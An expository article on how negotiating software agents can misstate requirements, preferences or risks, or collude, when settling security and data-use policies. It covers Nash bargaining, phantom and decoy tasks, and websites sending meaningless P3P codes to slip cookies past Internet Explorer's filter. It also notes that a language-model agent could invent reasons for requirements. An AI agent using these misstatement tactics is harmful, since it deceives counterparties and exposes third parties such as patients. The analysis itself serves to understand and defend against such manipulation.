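# Misrepresentation and collusion when software agents negotiate security policies

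## What do agents negotiate when they negotiate a security policy?

In security policy negotiation, organisations that share data, networks or services agree on the security terms. The result is a security policy, a machine-readable statement of who may do what with a resource and under which protections. People often settle these terms through letters and meetings. Since the late 1990s engineers have also written software to do this, partly because alliances gain and lose members too quickly for one-off paper agreements, and partly because two computers that open an encrypted connection must settle its terms before any data flows. The software relies on what each side reports about its own needs, so a side that reports falsely, or two sides that secretly coordinate their reports, may obtain a policy that honest reporting would not have produced.

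Suppose a hospital holds chest scans that a university laboratory wants for training a diagnostic program. The hospital and the laboratory are the parties. Each party has an agent, which is software that makes, accepts and rejects proposals on its behalf. A requirement is a term a party will not go without. The hospital requires the laboratory to delete its copies within 24 months, and the laboratory requires at least 12 months with them. A preference is how a party ranks the policies that meet its requirements. Any period from 12 to 24 months would be acceptable to both parties, but the hospital prefers a shorter one and the laboratory prefers a longer one. The agents may trade offers directly, or they may report to a mediator, a person or program that selects or proposes the policy under a set of rules that economists call a mechanism. In both cases, only the hospital knows that its actual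 limit is 24 months.

### Four kinds of terms

Most obviously, agents negotiate access to shared resources, such as which people at one organisation may open which files or run which programs at another. In an early paper, *On the Negotiation of Access Control Policies*, Gligor, Khurana and colleagues call the result a common access state, meaning all the permissions that each coalition member holds over the shared resources. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when several people own one document. In *Policy Negotiation for Co-owned Resources in Relationship-Based Access Control*, Mehregan and Fong (2016) designed a protocol in which co-owners draft an access policy together and each consent to it, while software checks the draft against formal criteria of availability.

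Parties also negotiate protection mechanisms, such as the encryption algorithm for a connection and the method for exchanging keys. Computers routinely do this through the Internet Key Exchange protocol (IKE), which sets up encrypted tunnels between machines. One machine sends a proposal, and the two settle on a combination of mechanisms that both allow.

A third subject of negotiation is which credentials to require. Gligor and colleagues describe two airlines that want to admit each other's travel agents to their systems. One airline requires an identity certificate and a digitally signed proof of job title, while the other accepts an identity certificate and an ordinary company identification. The airlines have to agree on one of these sets, or on a new one, before either admits anyone.

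Finally, agents negotiate terms of data use, which set what the recipient may use the data for once it has access, for how long, and whether it may pass them on. In *MINiDM*, a negotiation framework for data marketplaces (Gheisari, Salas and colleagues, 2025), agents bargain over six issues at once: the portion of the data, who receives it, the duration, the purpose, the permitted actions and the price.

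One agreement can contain all of these terms, as the hospital's would. The terms differ in how easily the other side can check them. A machine that claims to support an encryption algorithm has to use it on the first connection, so the other side can check the claim immediately. A laboratory's promise to use scans only for research is harder to check because it covers the laboratory's conduct over the next two years.

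### Who knows whose requirements

How much the parties can misreport depends on what they already know about each other. Gligor and colleagues sort negotiations into three classes on this basis. They call a requirement a "constraint".

In a negotiation with no constraints, all parties have the same objectives and know it. The paper's example is a university that shares research data with engineers from outside companies. The companies name the engineers on the project, and the university's system gives those engineers access. Strategy has no role because the university accepts any proposal. The paper adds that the parties usually restrict abuse of this openness beforehand, through agreements outside the software.

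When constraints are global, the parties may have different objectives, but each knows the objectives of all the others. For example, three airlines, D1, D2 and D3, want all three to have access to six types of route. An airline shares a route by giving another airline's staff the privileges to run the route's booking, billing and communications programs. The airlines have agreed that each will share at least one type and that the only airline controlling a type must share it. Where several control a type, the one with the fewest routes in it will share, which keeps access as narrow as possible. These rules settle everything except type 1, where D1 and D2 have five routes each. Any airline can therefore work out the two possible outcomes in advance. The only remaining advantage is in proposing first, since D1 would propose that D2 share type 1 and D2 would propose the reverse.

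The relevant case here is negotiation under local constraints, where the parties' objectives differ and at least some of those objectives are private. In the example for this class, three airlines have twelve routes between them, and two of the airlines have a requirement they may not reveal.

| Airline | Routes it controls | Requirements it can state | Requirement it keeps secret | Routes it shares in the end |
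|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1, 2, 3 | shares half as many routes as each of the others | none | 2 |
| D2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | shares twice as many routes as D1 | will not share route 6 | 4, 5 |
| D3 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | shares twice as many routes as D1; needs one of routes 2, 5 and 6 | will not share route 11 | 9, 10 |

Suppose D3 opens by proposing that D1 share route 2, D2 share 5 and 6, and D3 itself share 9 and 10. D2 rejects this because of route 6, without giving the reason, and proposes 4 and 5 for itself and 10 and 11 for D3. D3 rejects that because of route 11 and again proposes 9 and 10 for itself. Everyone accepts. No airline has stated its secret, but an attentive opponent could guess a good deal from which routes were dropped between proposals.

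Both refusals in this exchange are honest. Suppose D2 also refused to share route 5 because of a requirement it had invented. To D1 and D3, this would look exactly like the unexplained refusal over route 6. D3 needs one of routes 2, 5 and 6, so it would have to get route 2 from D1, and D1 could no longer choose to share route 1 instead.

Gligor and colleagues assume that every party knows which resources the others possess. They remark that tactics such as bluffing would undoubtedly appear without this assumption, and they put those negotiations outside the scope of their paper. That exclusion concerns bluffs about resources, but they also address bluffs about requirements and preferences. They cite a theorem that when an arbitrator picks from ranked lists, some party can gain by lying unless one party dictates the outcome. They leave the best strategy under local constraints as an open question,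 but conjecture that parties should start from an initial offer and concede if the others do.

Another of their examples shows why the harm a false report does to security can be hard to see. Two airlines, D1 and D2, trade routes, and each assigns a profit to the markets it could serve with them. Without a trade, D1 earns 180 and D2 earns 165. If D1 gives one US–Asia route for one Europe–Asia route, D1 earns 195 and D2 earns 210. If D1 gives two US–Asia routes for the one Europe–Asia route, the profits are the same as in the one-for-one trade. Gligor and colleagues favour the one-for-one trade because D2 has no use for the extra route, so granting it would violate the principle of least privilege (nobody should hold more access than their task needs). They also observe that the problem would fall under local constraints if each airline knew only its own figures. D2 could then falsely claim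 to need two US–Asia routes. D1 would hand them over and still earn 195, so it would have no loss to make it suspicious.

These are worked examples about access control, on paper. Nobody ran them with real airlines or real agents.

### Computing a policy that satisfies everyone

Once the parties have stated their requirements, finding a policy becomes a calculation. If P₁ is the set of policies that meet the first party's requirements, P₂ is the second party's set, and so on, then policy reconciliation is the search for a member of the intersection P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ. If the intersection is empty, some party has to relax a requirement or not take part.

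*Methods and Limitations of Security Policy Reconciliation* (McDaniel and Prakash, 2002) gives a small example. A company, widget.com, requires its conferencing program to encrypt all content with triple-DES or AES and to admit only employees. Alice, who is organising a session, wants to use only AES and admit only the BlueWidgets team. The intersection of the two sets of requirements is a session encrypted with AES and open to BlueWidgets members.

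McDaniel and Prakash deliberately combine access rules so that a person gets in only by meeting the conditions of every policy. This prevents a lax party from undoing another party's controls, but it also means that every restriction a party states takes effect, whether or not the party needs it. They ran into an innocent version of this problem, in which one policy requires one kind of certificate and another requires a ticket from a different system, so users must present both.

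McDaniel and Prakash model a policy as a set of choices, each of the form "exactly one of these options". Finding a solution to even one such policy is intractable in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the policies grow. They therefore allow each option to appear in at most one choice per policy. Across two policies, an option then appears in at most two choices, one from each policy, which makes an efficient algorithm possible. The algorithm removes options that only one policy contains and settles any choice with a single option left. It then draws the remaining choices as points, with a line between two points wherever they share an option, and looks for a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. Standard methods quickly find such a set or show that none exists.

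With a third policy, the same option can appear in three choices, the drawing no longer works, and the problem is intractable in the worst case. Reconciling two policies first and adding the third afterwards makes the result depend on the order, because the first two parties may settle on a combination of options that the third cannot accept when another combination would have suited all three. The paper's practical remedy is to rank the policies and drop the lower-ranked ones where they conflict. According to the paper, the policies encountered in practice usually had a structure simple enough to avoid the worst case.

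Whoever sets the ranking influences the result. In this design, the initiator, which is either a participant or an outside program, collects all the policies and computes the answer, and the others have to trust it to do so correctly. Each party can efficiently check that the answer meets its own policy's requirements, but it cannot tell from this check whether the initiator passed over another acceptable policy that it would have preferred.

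McDaniel and Prakash treat preferences only lightly, for instance by taking the first option on a list. Two years later, *Security Policy Reconciliation in Distributed Computing Environments*, by Wang, Jha and colleagues, treated them more fully. It represents a policy as a branching diagram. At some nodes the parties must take all the branches, and at others they must take exactly one. Where they must take one, each party may say which branches it prefers, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The algorithm intersects the permitted branches, merges the preferences, and then works down the diagram to find a "most preferred instance", an acceptable policy such that no other acceptable policy ranks higher in the merged preferences. In the paper's example, the two policies overlap on three ways of proving identity and two encryption algorithms, and the outcome is Kerberos (a ticket-based login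 system) with AES. Because all parties fill in the same diagram, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies and the size of the diagram.

Wang and colleagues built a two-policy version of the reconciliation algorithm into Condor, a system that runs computing jobs on other people's idle machines. Reconciliation took about 10 per cent of execution time with input and output included. When the two sides' preferences conflict, the program gives more weight to the resource owner's. Stated preferences can therefore affect the resulting policy, and the algorithm accepts both preferences and requirements as stated.

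### What is in use, and what is still a prototype

The most similar present-day systems are data spaces, where organisations share data under common rules without handing it to a central platform. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) writes rules and reference designs for them. According to IDSA's *Knowledge Base* (2026), a software agent called a connector represents each participant, and its tasks include negotiating data-sharing contracts. A contract offer states the conditions under which a provider will release its data. IDSA's *Contract Negotiation* describes a "(semi-)automated" process through which connectors agree on these conditions.

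The messages follow a common standard, the Dataspace Protocol. The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group's *Dataspace Protocol* (2025) is a stable release, and by April 2026 the protocol had reached the draft stage as an international standard. The protocol defines a negotiation as a series of states, such as requested, offered and agreed. IDSA's *Specification* has both sides track the current state and ends the negotiation if their records differ. NATO's *Contract Offer Message* shows military interest, since the alliance's profile for data spaces makes the protocol's offer message mandatory, but a profile doesn't prove that anyone has a system running.

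Open-source connectors implement the protocol. Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Contributors Manual* describes one that moves a negotiation from state to state automatically once someone has started it. A separate service can decide whether a deal is acceptable. The connector documented in Dataloft's *Contract negotiation* queries a contract service at each step about whether to continue, and the service returns accept or reject.

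Car makers and their suppliers already use a modest form of this negotiation. Catena-X's *How to conclude Data Exchange Contracts* (2024), a guide for members of the automotive industry's data space, explains how two companies' connectors conclude a contract that binds both companies under German law. The provider publishes a data set with its terms attached. The consumer's connector presents credentials, sees the data sets open to it, and makes an offer on the provider's terms. The provider's connector accepts by repeating those terms. As of October 2024, the consumer could accept all the terms or none. Catena-X planned to add counter-offers and automatic acceptance under conditions each participant would define.

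That limitation also protects against some misrepresentation. A consumer's agent can hardly exaggerate requirements that it is never asked to state. The main things an agent can still falsify are its credentials and its promise to keep to the terms. Allowing counter-offers would give consumers a real say in the policy, but also a reason to overstate their requirements.

Several designs go further towards bargaining. ASCS's *EVES 005*, a specification built on the Dataspace Protocol, lets software automatically accept offers that meet preset criteria and ask the user to confirm when needed. Prometheus-X's *Consent/contracts negotiating agent BB* describes an agent that drafts proposals from an organisation's stored contract profile or an individual's consent preferences. Both documents are specifications, so they are not evidence that the designs are in use.

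The MINiDM framework of Gheisari and colleagues is a simulated prototype in which two agents, one for a data provider and one for a consumer, exchange offers and counter-offers over the six issues listed earlier. Each agent scores an offer with the formula U = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ, where each x is the value of one issue on a scale from 0 to 1 and each w is the weight the party gives it. Because the terms multiply, a very bad value on one heavily weighted issue greatly lowers the whole score. Every counter-offer must improve on the opponent's last offer and concede something from the agent's own previous one. In repeated simulations on a bank's marketing data, MINiDM reached agreement more often than a take-it-or-leave-it rule or a simpler protocol of stepwise concessions, most clearly when the parties' preferences overlapped by 70 to 90 per cent. Its agreement rate fell sharply when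 there was little overlap.

These simulations cover data-use terms, including price, so they are closer to security negotiation than most bargaining research is. They do not test dishonesty, since the parties' weights are fixed inputs, and the paper leaves incomplete or asymmetric information to future work. Its fairness measure compares the two final scores, so a provider could get a better deal by overstating the weight it puts on privacy, and the measure might still rate the result as balanced.

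Gheisari and colleagues call their agents "AI-driven", but the agents calculate with formulas and rules. An agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a contract and write a reply, could argue for a requirement in prose and invent reasons for it. It would not need a new protocol. Dataloft's connector waits for an accept or a reject from its contract service, and a fixed rule, a formula or a language model could each supply that answer. Experiments on language models that bargain over prices are therefore indirect evidence about security negotiation.

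### Misstatement, collusion and attacks from outside

A misstatement is a false report of a requirement, preference, resource or capability. The hospital exaggerates if it reports a limit of 14 months when its real limit is 24, which shrinks the negotiable range from 12–24 months to 12–14. It invents a requirement if it claims that a regulator forbids copies outside the hospital's building when no regulator does. The laboratory hides something if it leaves a commercial partner off a list of intended recipients that it presents as complete. It misstates a capability if it says its servers encrypt stored files and they don't. Keeping quiet is not always misstatement. Airline D2 never explained its refusal of route 6, but it refused only what it really would not share.

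Collusion is hidden coordination between two or more participants at the expense of another party. Two laboratories that both want the scans might agree beforehand to tell the hospital that neither can work under its preferred safeguards, so that the hospital drops those safeguards. A mediator might pass the hospital's true limit to the laboratory's agent. Open coordination does not count as collusion under this definition. Gligor and colleagues expect the members of a coalition to act together against one that breaks an agreement, for example by revoking its access, and this threat works best when everybody knows about it.

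An outsider has no place in the negotiation and attacks it by forging messages or altering them in transit. The outsider might delete the strongest encryption algorithm from a list so that both sides settle for a weaker one. This is called a downgrade because it steers the negotiation to weaker protection than the parties could have agreed on. An insider can also cause a downgrade by claiming not to support the strong algorithm. Digital signatures and encrypted channels are the usual defence against outsiders, but they do much less against a party that makes misstatements, because its messages are authentic and unaltered. IDSA likewise notes in its rules on trust that a cryptographic identity shows that a participant controls certain keys but does not reveal its intentions. The distinction between outsiders and insiders blurs when an outsider takes over one party's agent and has it report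 false requirements. The other parties then receive a misstatement in that party's name, which that party may know nothing about.

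## What can a party gain by misstating its requirements?

A party gains from a false report when the report moves the policy towards what the party really wants and the other parties still sign. A party can misreport in several ways, which carry different risks for that party.

The simplest misstatement is to exaggerate a requirement, as the hospital does when it gives its limit as 14 months instead of 24. Policy reconciliation then excludes every period longer than the stated limit. The risk is that the parties fail to agree. If the laboratory had needed 15 months rather than 12, they would have found no policy, although the hospital could easily have accepted 15.

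A party can also invent a requirement to trade away. Suppose the laboratory insists on a right to pass the scans to a commercial partner, although it has none. When the hospital objects, the laboratory drops the demand and asks for six more months with the scans in return. Rules like MINiDM's, which require every counter-offer to concede something, make this easier because an agent can concede the worthless demand first. If the hospital unexpectedly agrees to the demand, the laboratory loses nothing, but it holds a permission it has no use for and the scans are more exposed than anyone needed.

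A party that hides a resource or capability limits what the others think to ask for. The laboratory might have a secure room where its staff could analyse the scans without taking copies. If it tells the hospital that it has no such room, the hospital will probably settle for a date by which the laboratory must delete its copies.

Exaggerating, inventing and hiding make a party seem to have less to give. Understating a risk makes it seem safer to deal with than it is. For example, a laboratory that conceals a recent break-in on its servers can expect more access and lighter conditions.

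### How a bargaining rule responds to false reports

How much a lie earns depends on the rule that turns reports into a policy. The standard rule in the theory is the Nash bargaining solution, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. A party's gain is the amount by which a policy improves on having no deal, and the rule selects the policy for which the product of all the parties' gains is largest. Bharadwaj and Baras (2002), in *Negotiating Access Control Policies Between Autonomous Domains*, used this rule to predict how organisations would agree on access to each other's resources. They list five conditions that, as Nash showed, only this solution meets:

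- No party ends up worse off than without a deal.
- Parties in identical positions get equal treatment.
- The units in which a party scores the outcomes make no difference.
- No other outcome would be better for everyone.
- Adding inferior options does not change the result.

None of these conditions concerns honesty. Suppose the hospital and the laboratory bargain only over the number of months, x. The laboratory's gain is x − 12 and the hospital's is 24 − x, and the product (x − 12)(24 − x) is largest at 18 months. If the hospital falsely claims that it can accept at most 14 months, the rule maximises (x − 12)(14 − x) instead and selects 13 months. The hospital's real gain rises from 6 to 11, and the laboratory's falls from 6 to 1.

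Any rule that responds to reports has this weakness, not only Nash's formula. A party that knows what the others will truthfully report can go through the policies the rule might select, choose its favourite, and report whatever preferences lead to it. For example, a hospital that knows the laboratory's minimum is 12 months, and claims a limit of L months, gets a period of (12 + L)/2 months, so it can decide which period it wants and work out what to claim. A rule can avoid this by largely ignoring the reports, for instance by letting one randomly chosen party decide everything, but then it misses many policies that would have suited both sides. Impossibility theorems limit what rules between these extremes can achieve.

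A party can state its requirements truthfully and still gain by misstating its preferences. Suppose the laboratory badly wants to avoid ending up with nothing, so the first few months matter far more to it than later ones. If its true gain is √(x − 12) and it reports this, the Nash solution is 16 months. If it instead reports its gain as x − 12, it gets 18. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises earlier work on the Nash rule, which shows that when everyone knows how the parties rank the outcomes, each does best to report as little risk aversion as its ranking allows, whatever the others report.

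When both sides distort, the distortions may partly cancel. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two agents who divide several goods and may each report false preferences. Under a class of rules that includes Nash's, the two can settle on the division they would have reached by trading at market prices from equal budgets, and neither then gains by changing its report. Kıbrıs extended the analysis to more parties and to public goods, which all the parties share. In these settings, manipulation may lead to an inefficient outcome, meaning that another outcome would have suited some parties better and none worse. Good outcomes remain possible, but for public goods, even with only two parties, they depend on further assumptions about what the parties want. Because all the parties to a common security policy live under the same terms, the policy is closer to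 a public good than to a set of goods to be divided, and Sobel's reassuring result may therefore carry over badly.

### Three agencies that share intelligence

The second example in Bharadwaj and Baras concerns access to sensitive resources, so it is closer to security negotiation than the economists' models are. Three intelligence agencies own 7, 4 and 10 sources. Each can open some of its sources to both of the others, but every agency that knows about a source may compromise it, with probability 0.1 for agency 1, 0.5 for agency 2 and 0.2 for agency 3. A compromised source is useless, and the agencies cannot detect the compromise. Each agency wants access to as many uncompromised sources as possible.

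A source that all three agencies know stays uncompromised with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. A source that agency i keeps to itself does so with probability 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is that agency's own risk. If agency i shares sᵢ sources and the three agencies share S in total, then

gain of agency i = 0.36 × S − sᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Each agency receives 0.36 of a usable source for every source in the pool, including those it contributed, but gives up the better odds it would have had on its own sources by keeping them private. For agency 1, sharing is worthwhile only if it supplies no more than 40 per cent of the pool. The limits for agencies 2 and 3 are 72 and 45 per cent. With honest reports, the Nash solution has the agencies share 4, 4 and 5 sources.

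Bharadwaj and Baras assume perfect knowledge, meaning that every agency knows the others' resources and how they value outcomes, and they leave partial knowledge to future research. Their model therefore doesn't allow for lies, but it can with a small change: one agency misreports the most it can share, and the others believe it. The figures below were calculated from their formula with that change and are not results from the paper.

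| Reports | Sources shared by agencies 1, 2, 3 | Gain of agency 1 | Gain of agency 2 | Gain of agency 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4, 4, 5 | 1.08 | 2.68 | 0.68 | 4.44 |
| Agency 1 claims it can share at most 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 0.76 | 3.98 |
| Agency 1 claims at most 2 | 2, 4, 3 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 3.52 |
| Agency 1 claims at most 1 | 1, 4, 3 | 1.98 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 3.34 |
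| Agency 1 claims it can share none | 0, 4, 2 | 2.16 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 2.88 |
| Agency 2 claims it can share at most 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 0.56 | 2.08 |

Agency 1 can tell this lie by claiming to own only three of its seven sources, or by admitting to seven and inventing a rule against sharing more than three. The formula gives the same result either way. The lower the number it claims, the more agency 1 gains and the smaller the total becomes. Agency 2 takes most of the loss. Agency 3 does slightly better when agency 1 claims a limit of 3 or 2, so it would have no motive to expose the lie if it noticed.

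The last row shows a lie that leaves agency 2 worse off. Agency 2 gains only 0.28 by withholding two sources, because it loses 0.50 and gets back 0.36 for each source it shares. But the other two agencies were sharing nine sources largely because agency 2 shared four. They cut their contribution to four, and agency 2 loses 5 × 0.36 = 1.80. By contrast, when agency 1 claims a limit of 1, it gains 1.62 by withholding three sources and loses only 0.72 from the others' response. A party benefits from withholding when sharing causes it a large loss and its partners will keep sharing without its contributions.

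Agency 2 does much better with a false report about risk. Suppose it claims the same 0.1 probability of compromise as agency 1. The reported figures then give a source known to all three agencies a 0.648 probability of staying safe, though the real probability is still 0.36, and the Nash solution is to share all 21 sources. Agency 2's gain rises to 5.56 and agency 1's to 1.26, while agency 3 gets −0.44, which is worse than no deal. Agency 3 would not find out, since nobody in this model can detect a compromised source. The total gain rises to 6.38 because agency 2's gain more than doubles.

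Agency 2 also has a strong motive for this lie. So far the choice has been between a deal among all three agencies and no deal, but Bharadwaj and Baras also allow smaller coalitions. Agencies 1 and 3 alone would share all 17 of their sources and could each expect 12.24 usable ones. The honest deal with agency 2 gives them only 7.38 and 8.68, so they would do better to leave it out. If they believe agency 2's claim of 0.1, they each expect 13.6 usable sources from including it, but they would actually get 7.56.

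These results are theoretical. In a follow-up paper, *Towards automated negotiation of access control policies*, Bharadwaj and Baras (2003) aimed to develop agents that could negotiate such policies with minimal human guidance. In practice, such an agent would not know the other parties' figures, so it could not calculate in advance whether a given lie would help or backfire.

### Lies that need little information

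In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) found lies that need far less knowledge of the other side. They study two agents that each have a list of jobs and can save effort by dividing the jobs differently. Their standard example is two postmen who start from the same post office with letters for overlapping sets of addresses. An agent's gain is the effort of doing its own jobs alone minus the effort of the jobs it does under the deal, and the rule again maximises the product of the gains. Their earlier paper, *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, examined agents that hide jobs, and the 1996 paper distinguishes three lies.

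An agent can gain by hiding one of its tasks. Suppose two postmen each have letters for a near address, at a distance of 1, and a far address, at a distance of 2 in another direction. Serving both addresses would cost each postman 6 in return trips. If both are honest, one goes to each address, assigned at random, and the average gain is 3. If one postman hides his letter for the near address, he appears to need only a trip of cost 4. Sending him to the far address would then appear to save him nothing, so the rule sends him to the near one. He delivers the hidden letter there as well and gains 4, compared with an average of 3 if he had been honest.

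A phantom task is one that an agent claims to have but that does not exist, so the agent could not produce it if asked. In another example, two postmen both have letters for addresses a and b. The trip to b is worth 4 to whoever gets it and the trip to a is worth 2, so if the trips are assigned by chance, each postman again gains 3 on average. One postman then claims to have an extra letter for a distant address beyond b. The other would lose by going that far, so the liar gets the trip to b and gains 4. The other postman never finds out that the letter doesn't exist, because the liar kept the task of delivering it.

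A decoy task does not exist when an agent declares it, but the agent can create it on demand. A postman, for example, can quickly write a letter to any address. If both agents in the example are honest, each gains 1.5. If one declares a decoy letter to an address it would pass anyway, but which makes the combined round look much longer, it gains 1.72 and the other gains 0.5. An agent needs to know only that its own jobs require more work in total than the other agent's to construct a decoy that may increase its gain and will never reduce it.

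Whether an agent gains from a particular lie depends on the work and on the kinds of deal the rules allow. A pure deal is a fixed division of the jobs. A mixed deal adds a lottery over which agent gets which share, and an all-or-nothing deal is a lottery in which one agent does everything. The table lists the kinds of deal under which each lie can help the agent telling it.

| Kind of work | Hiding a task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
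|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive: combining two lists of jobs never costs more than doing them separately (postal rounds) | pure, mixed | pure; the others too if the penalty for discovery is small | pure, mixed, all-or-nothing |
| Concave: extra jobs add no more cost to a longer list than to part of it (database queries) | pure, mixed | pure | pure |
| Modular: two lists cost their sum minus the overlap (sending faxes) | pure, mixed | none | none |

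Lotteries discourage phantom tasks because the draw may assign the task to the other agent, who will then ask for a letter that doesn't exist. In concave and modular domains, all-or-nothing deals make all of these lies unprofitable, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* also reported.

That result would be hard to use in security negotiation. A hospital is unlikely to let a coin toss decide whether the laboratory has to encrypt its scans. The agents in these models can also always do their own jobs without interfering with each other, whereas a hospital and a laboratory want to move the same deletion date in opposite directions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein warn that a mechanism's properties may not carry over to settings where goals conflict.

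The difference between phantoms and decoys does carry over to security policies. If the hospital falsely claims that a regulator forbids copies outside its building, the laboratory can expose the claim by asking to see the regulation. If the hospital instead cites an internal policy against outside copies, asking for evidence would not expose the misstatement, because the hospital can write a real policy when asked, even if only to win the argument.

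### When several parties exaggerate

Every row of the agencies' table has only one liar. Agency 3 could copy agency 1 and claim that it can share nothing. If the other two are honest, this works as well for agency 3 as it did for agency 1, and its gain rises from 0.68 to 2.16. But if agencies 1 and 3 both make the claim, only agency 2 has sources left to share. It would lose 0.14 on each one, so it refuses. All three agencies then gain nothing and lose a deal that was worth 4.44, even though each lie would have been more profitable than honesty if the other agencies had been honest.

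More moderate lies could succeed. If agencies 1 and 3 each claim a limit of one source, the solution is for agencies 1, 2 and 3 to share 1, 4 and 1 sources. The two liars gain 1.26 and 1.36, each more than it would gain by being honest, and agency 2 gains 0.16. But neither liar knows how far the other will go. A hospital that claims a limit of 14 months can still reach an agreement if the laboratory honestly says it needs 12. If the laboratory claims to need 16, the two agents report that no acceptable policy exists, although any period from 12 to 24 months would have suited both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein make the same point about agents that try to outguess each other, and add that the guessing takes effort.

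Evidence from price bargaining suggests that people are slow to stop misrepresenting what they want once honesty becomes the better choice. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that decision makers persistently offer less or ask for more than the true value, even under rules where telling the truth is always the better strategy. The paper describes this as a possible innate bias towards misrepresentation, against both the bidder's interest and the common interest. It concerns people and prices, not software and security terms, but people also decide what requirements their agents will state, and they may bring the same habit to that task.

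### What repetition and reputation change

A party that expects to negotiate with the others again has more to lose by lying. Suppose that the three agencies renegotiate regularly, that agency 1 claims a limit of one source each time, and that the others stop dealing with it for good once they catch it. Agency 1 gains 1.98 per round until then, against 1.08 for honesty. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, lying gains it more on average than honesty as long as the chance of discovery is below about 9 per cent per round. If the chance of another round is only 50 per cent, that threshold rises to about 83 per cent. This calculation also uses the Bharadwaj and Baras model, with exclusion as an added assumption. It suggests that reputation will do little to deter lying in short-lived alliances, which created much of the demand for automated negotiation.

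The calculation also assumes that lies are discovered, but for many requirements, no later event would reveal a lie. If the hospital says its limit is 14 months and the laboratory deletes the scans after 13, nothing afterwards will show that the real limit was 24. An invented secrecy rule is no easier to detect in the tenth negotiation than in the first. False claims about capability are more likely to be discovered, since a break-in may eventually show that the laboratory never encrypted its files.

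Repeated negotiation can even create a reason to lie. A hospital that once agrees to 20 months has revealed that its limit is at least 20, and the laboratory can start from there next time. The hospital may therefore turn down a period it could accept, losing the deal now, to keep its claim that its limit is 14 credible. Building a reputation for toughness conflicts with building one for honesty, and both reputations are more valuable when an agent records past offers.

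### People outside the negotiation

In price bargaining, a successful lie mostly moves money from one party to another. A security policy protects people who have no agent in the negotiation, and a lie can reduce their protection without making any party worse off. If the laboratory falsely says that its software cannot read encrypted files, the hospital may agree to share patients' scans unencrypted in return for an early look at the diagnostic program. Both parties might be content with that deal, but the patients would bear the added risk of a leak. In the airline example from Gligor and colleagues, D1 could likewise share an unnecessary route without losing profit, but more people would then have access to its systems.

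The agencies' model can be used to quantify such harm. If the sources are people, they care how many of the 21 end up compromised, which the agencies' gains only partly reflect. With no sharing, the expected number is 4.7. The honest deal raises it to 9.6, mainly because agencies 1 and 3 share nine of their sources with agency 2, which compromises half of the sources it knows. Agency 2's understated risk raises it to 13.4. Agency 1's false claim that it can share only one source lowers it to 7.1, because fewer sources are shared, but also reduces the other agencies' expected usable sources by 2.0.

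## Has machine negotiation of security terms been gamed before?

In a calculation, Agency 2 gained by understating the risk it posed to the other agencies' sources. Website operators have made the same kind of misstatement to real browsers, which accepted it automatically. Attackers on a network can also steer two honest computers towards weak encryption. The browser and encryption cases concern security or privacy terms in systems the public used every day, so they are more direct evidence than models of bargaining, although neither involved AI agents.

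### Privacy policies in code

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which let websites state their privacy policies in a form that software could read. The full policy was a detailed file, but a site could also send a compact policy, a string of three- and four-character codes, with a cookie (a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser). For example, TEL meant the site might telephone people to sell them things, and NOR meant it kept no data beyond the current session.

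The negotiation was as simple as the one between Catena-X's connectors. The site stated its terms, and the browser, as the user's agent, accepted or rejected the cookie. According to Microsoft's documentation page *MSIEPrivacySettings element*, Internet Explorer's treatment of a cookie depended partly on the content of the compact policy. The browser was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the one whose site the user is visiting, often an advertiser.

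| What came with a third-party cookie | What Internet Explorer did by default |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | blocked the cookie |
| Codes admitting that the company used identifying data and gave users no choice about it | blocked the cookie |
| Codes stating that users had a choice | accepted the cookie |
| A meaningless string | accepted the cookie |

The browser accepted meaningless strings because its filter looked only for combinations of codes that counted as unsatisfactory. It ignored codes it did not recognise and did not check whether required ones were missing. P3P also treated an omission as a denial, so a site that listed no categories of data was in effect stating that it collected none. A company that used identifying data without offering a choice could therefore send nonsense to keep a cookie that it would have lost by describing its practices honestly.

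For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote software to look for codes that did not exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other. The software found at least one such error on 11,176 sites, or 34 per cent. Internet Explorer's default setting would have let through about 98 per cent of the faulty policies. Most of the addresses came from a search engine's store of sites known to have compact policies, so the 34 per cent applies to sites that used P3P, not to the whole web.

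Many of the errors were probably innocent, such as swapped letters or a code from an early draft of the standard. Six domains that hosted many sites accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the faulty policies, so a few careless hosts could raise the total a lot. Other cases are hard to explain as slips. In 2009 Facebook's entire compact policy was the word HONK, which is not a P3P code, and in 2010 Amazon's was AMZN. Leon and colleagues conclude that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter and gave no thought to accuracy. They inferred that motive from patterns in the codes and from online advice, without interviewing the administrators.

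Some of the advice came from Microsoft. Internet Explorer sometimes treated a site's own content as a third party's when it appeared inside a frame, and blocked its cookies. A Microsoft support page suggested solving the problem with a compact policy that lacked required codes and did not describe any particular site's practices. The study found this policy on 2,756 sites. Their administrators may have had nothing to hide, but the filter had broken their sites and a false statement was the easiest way to fix them.

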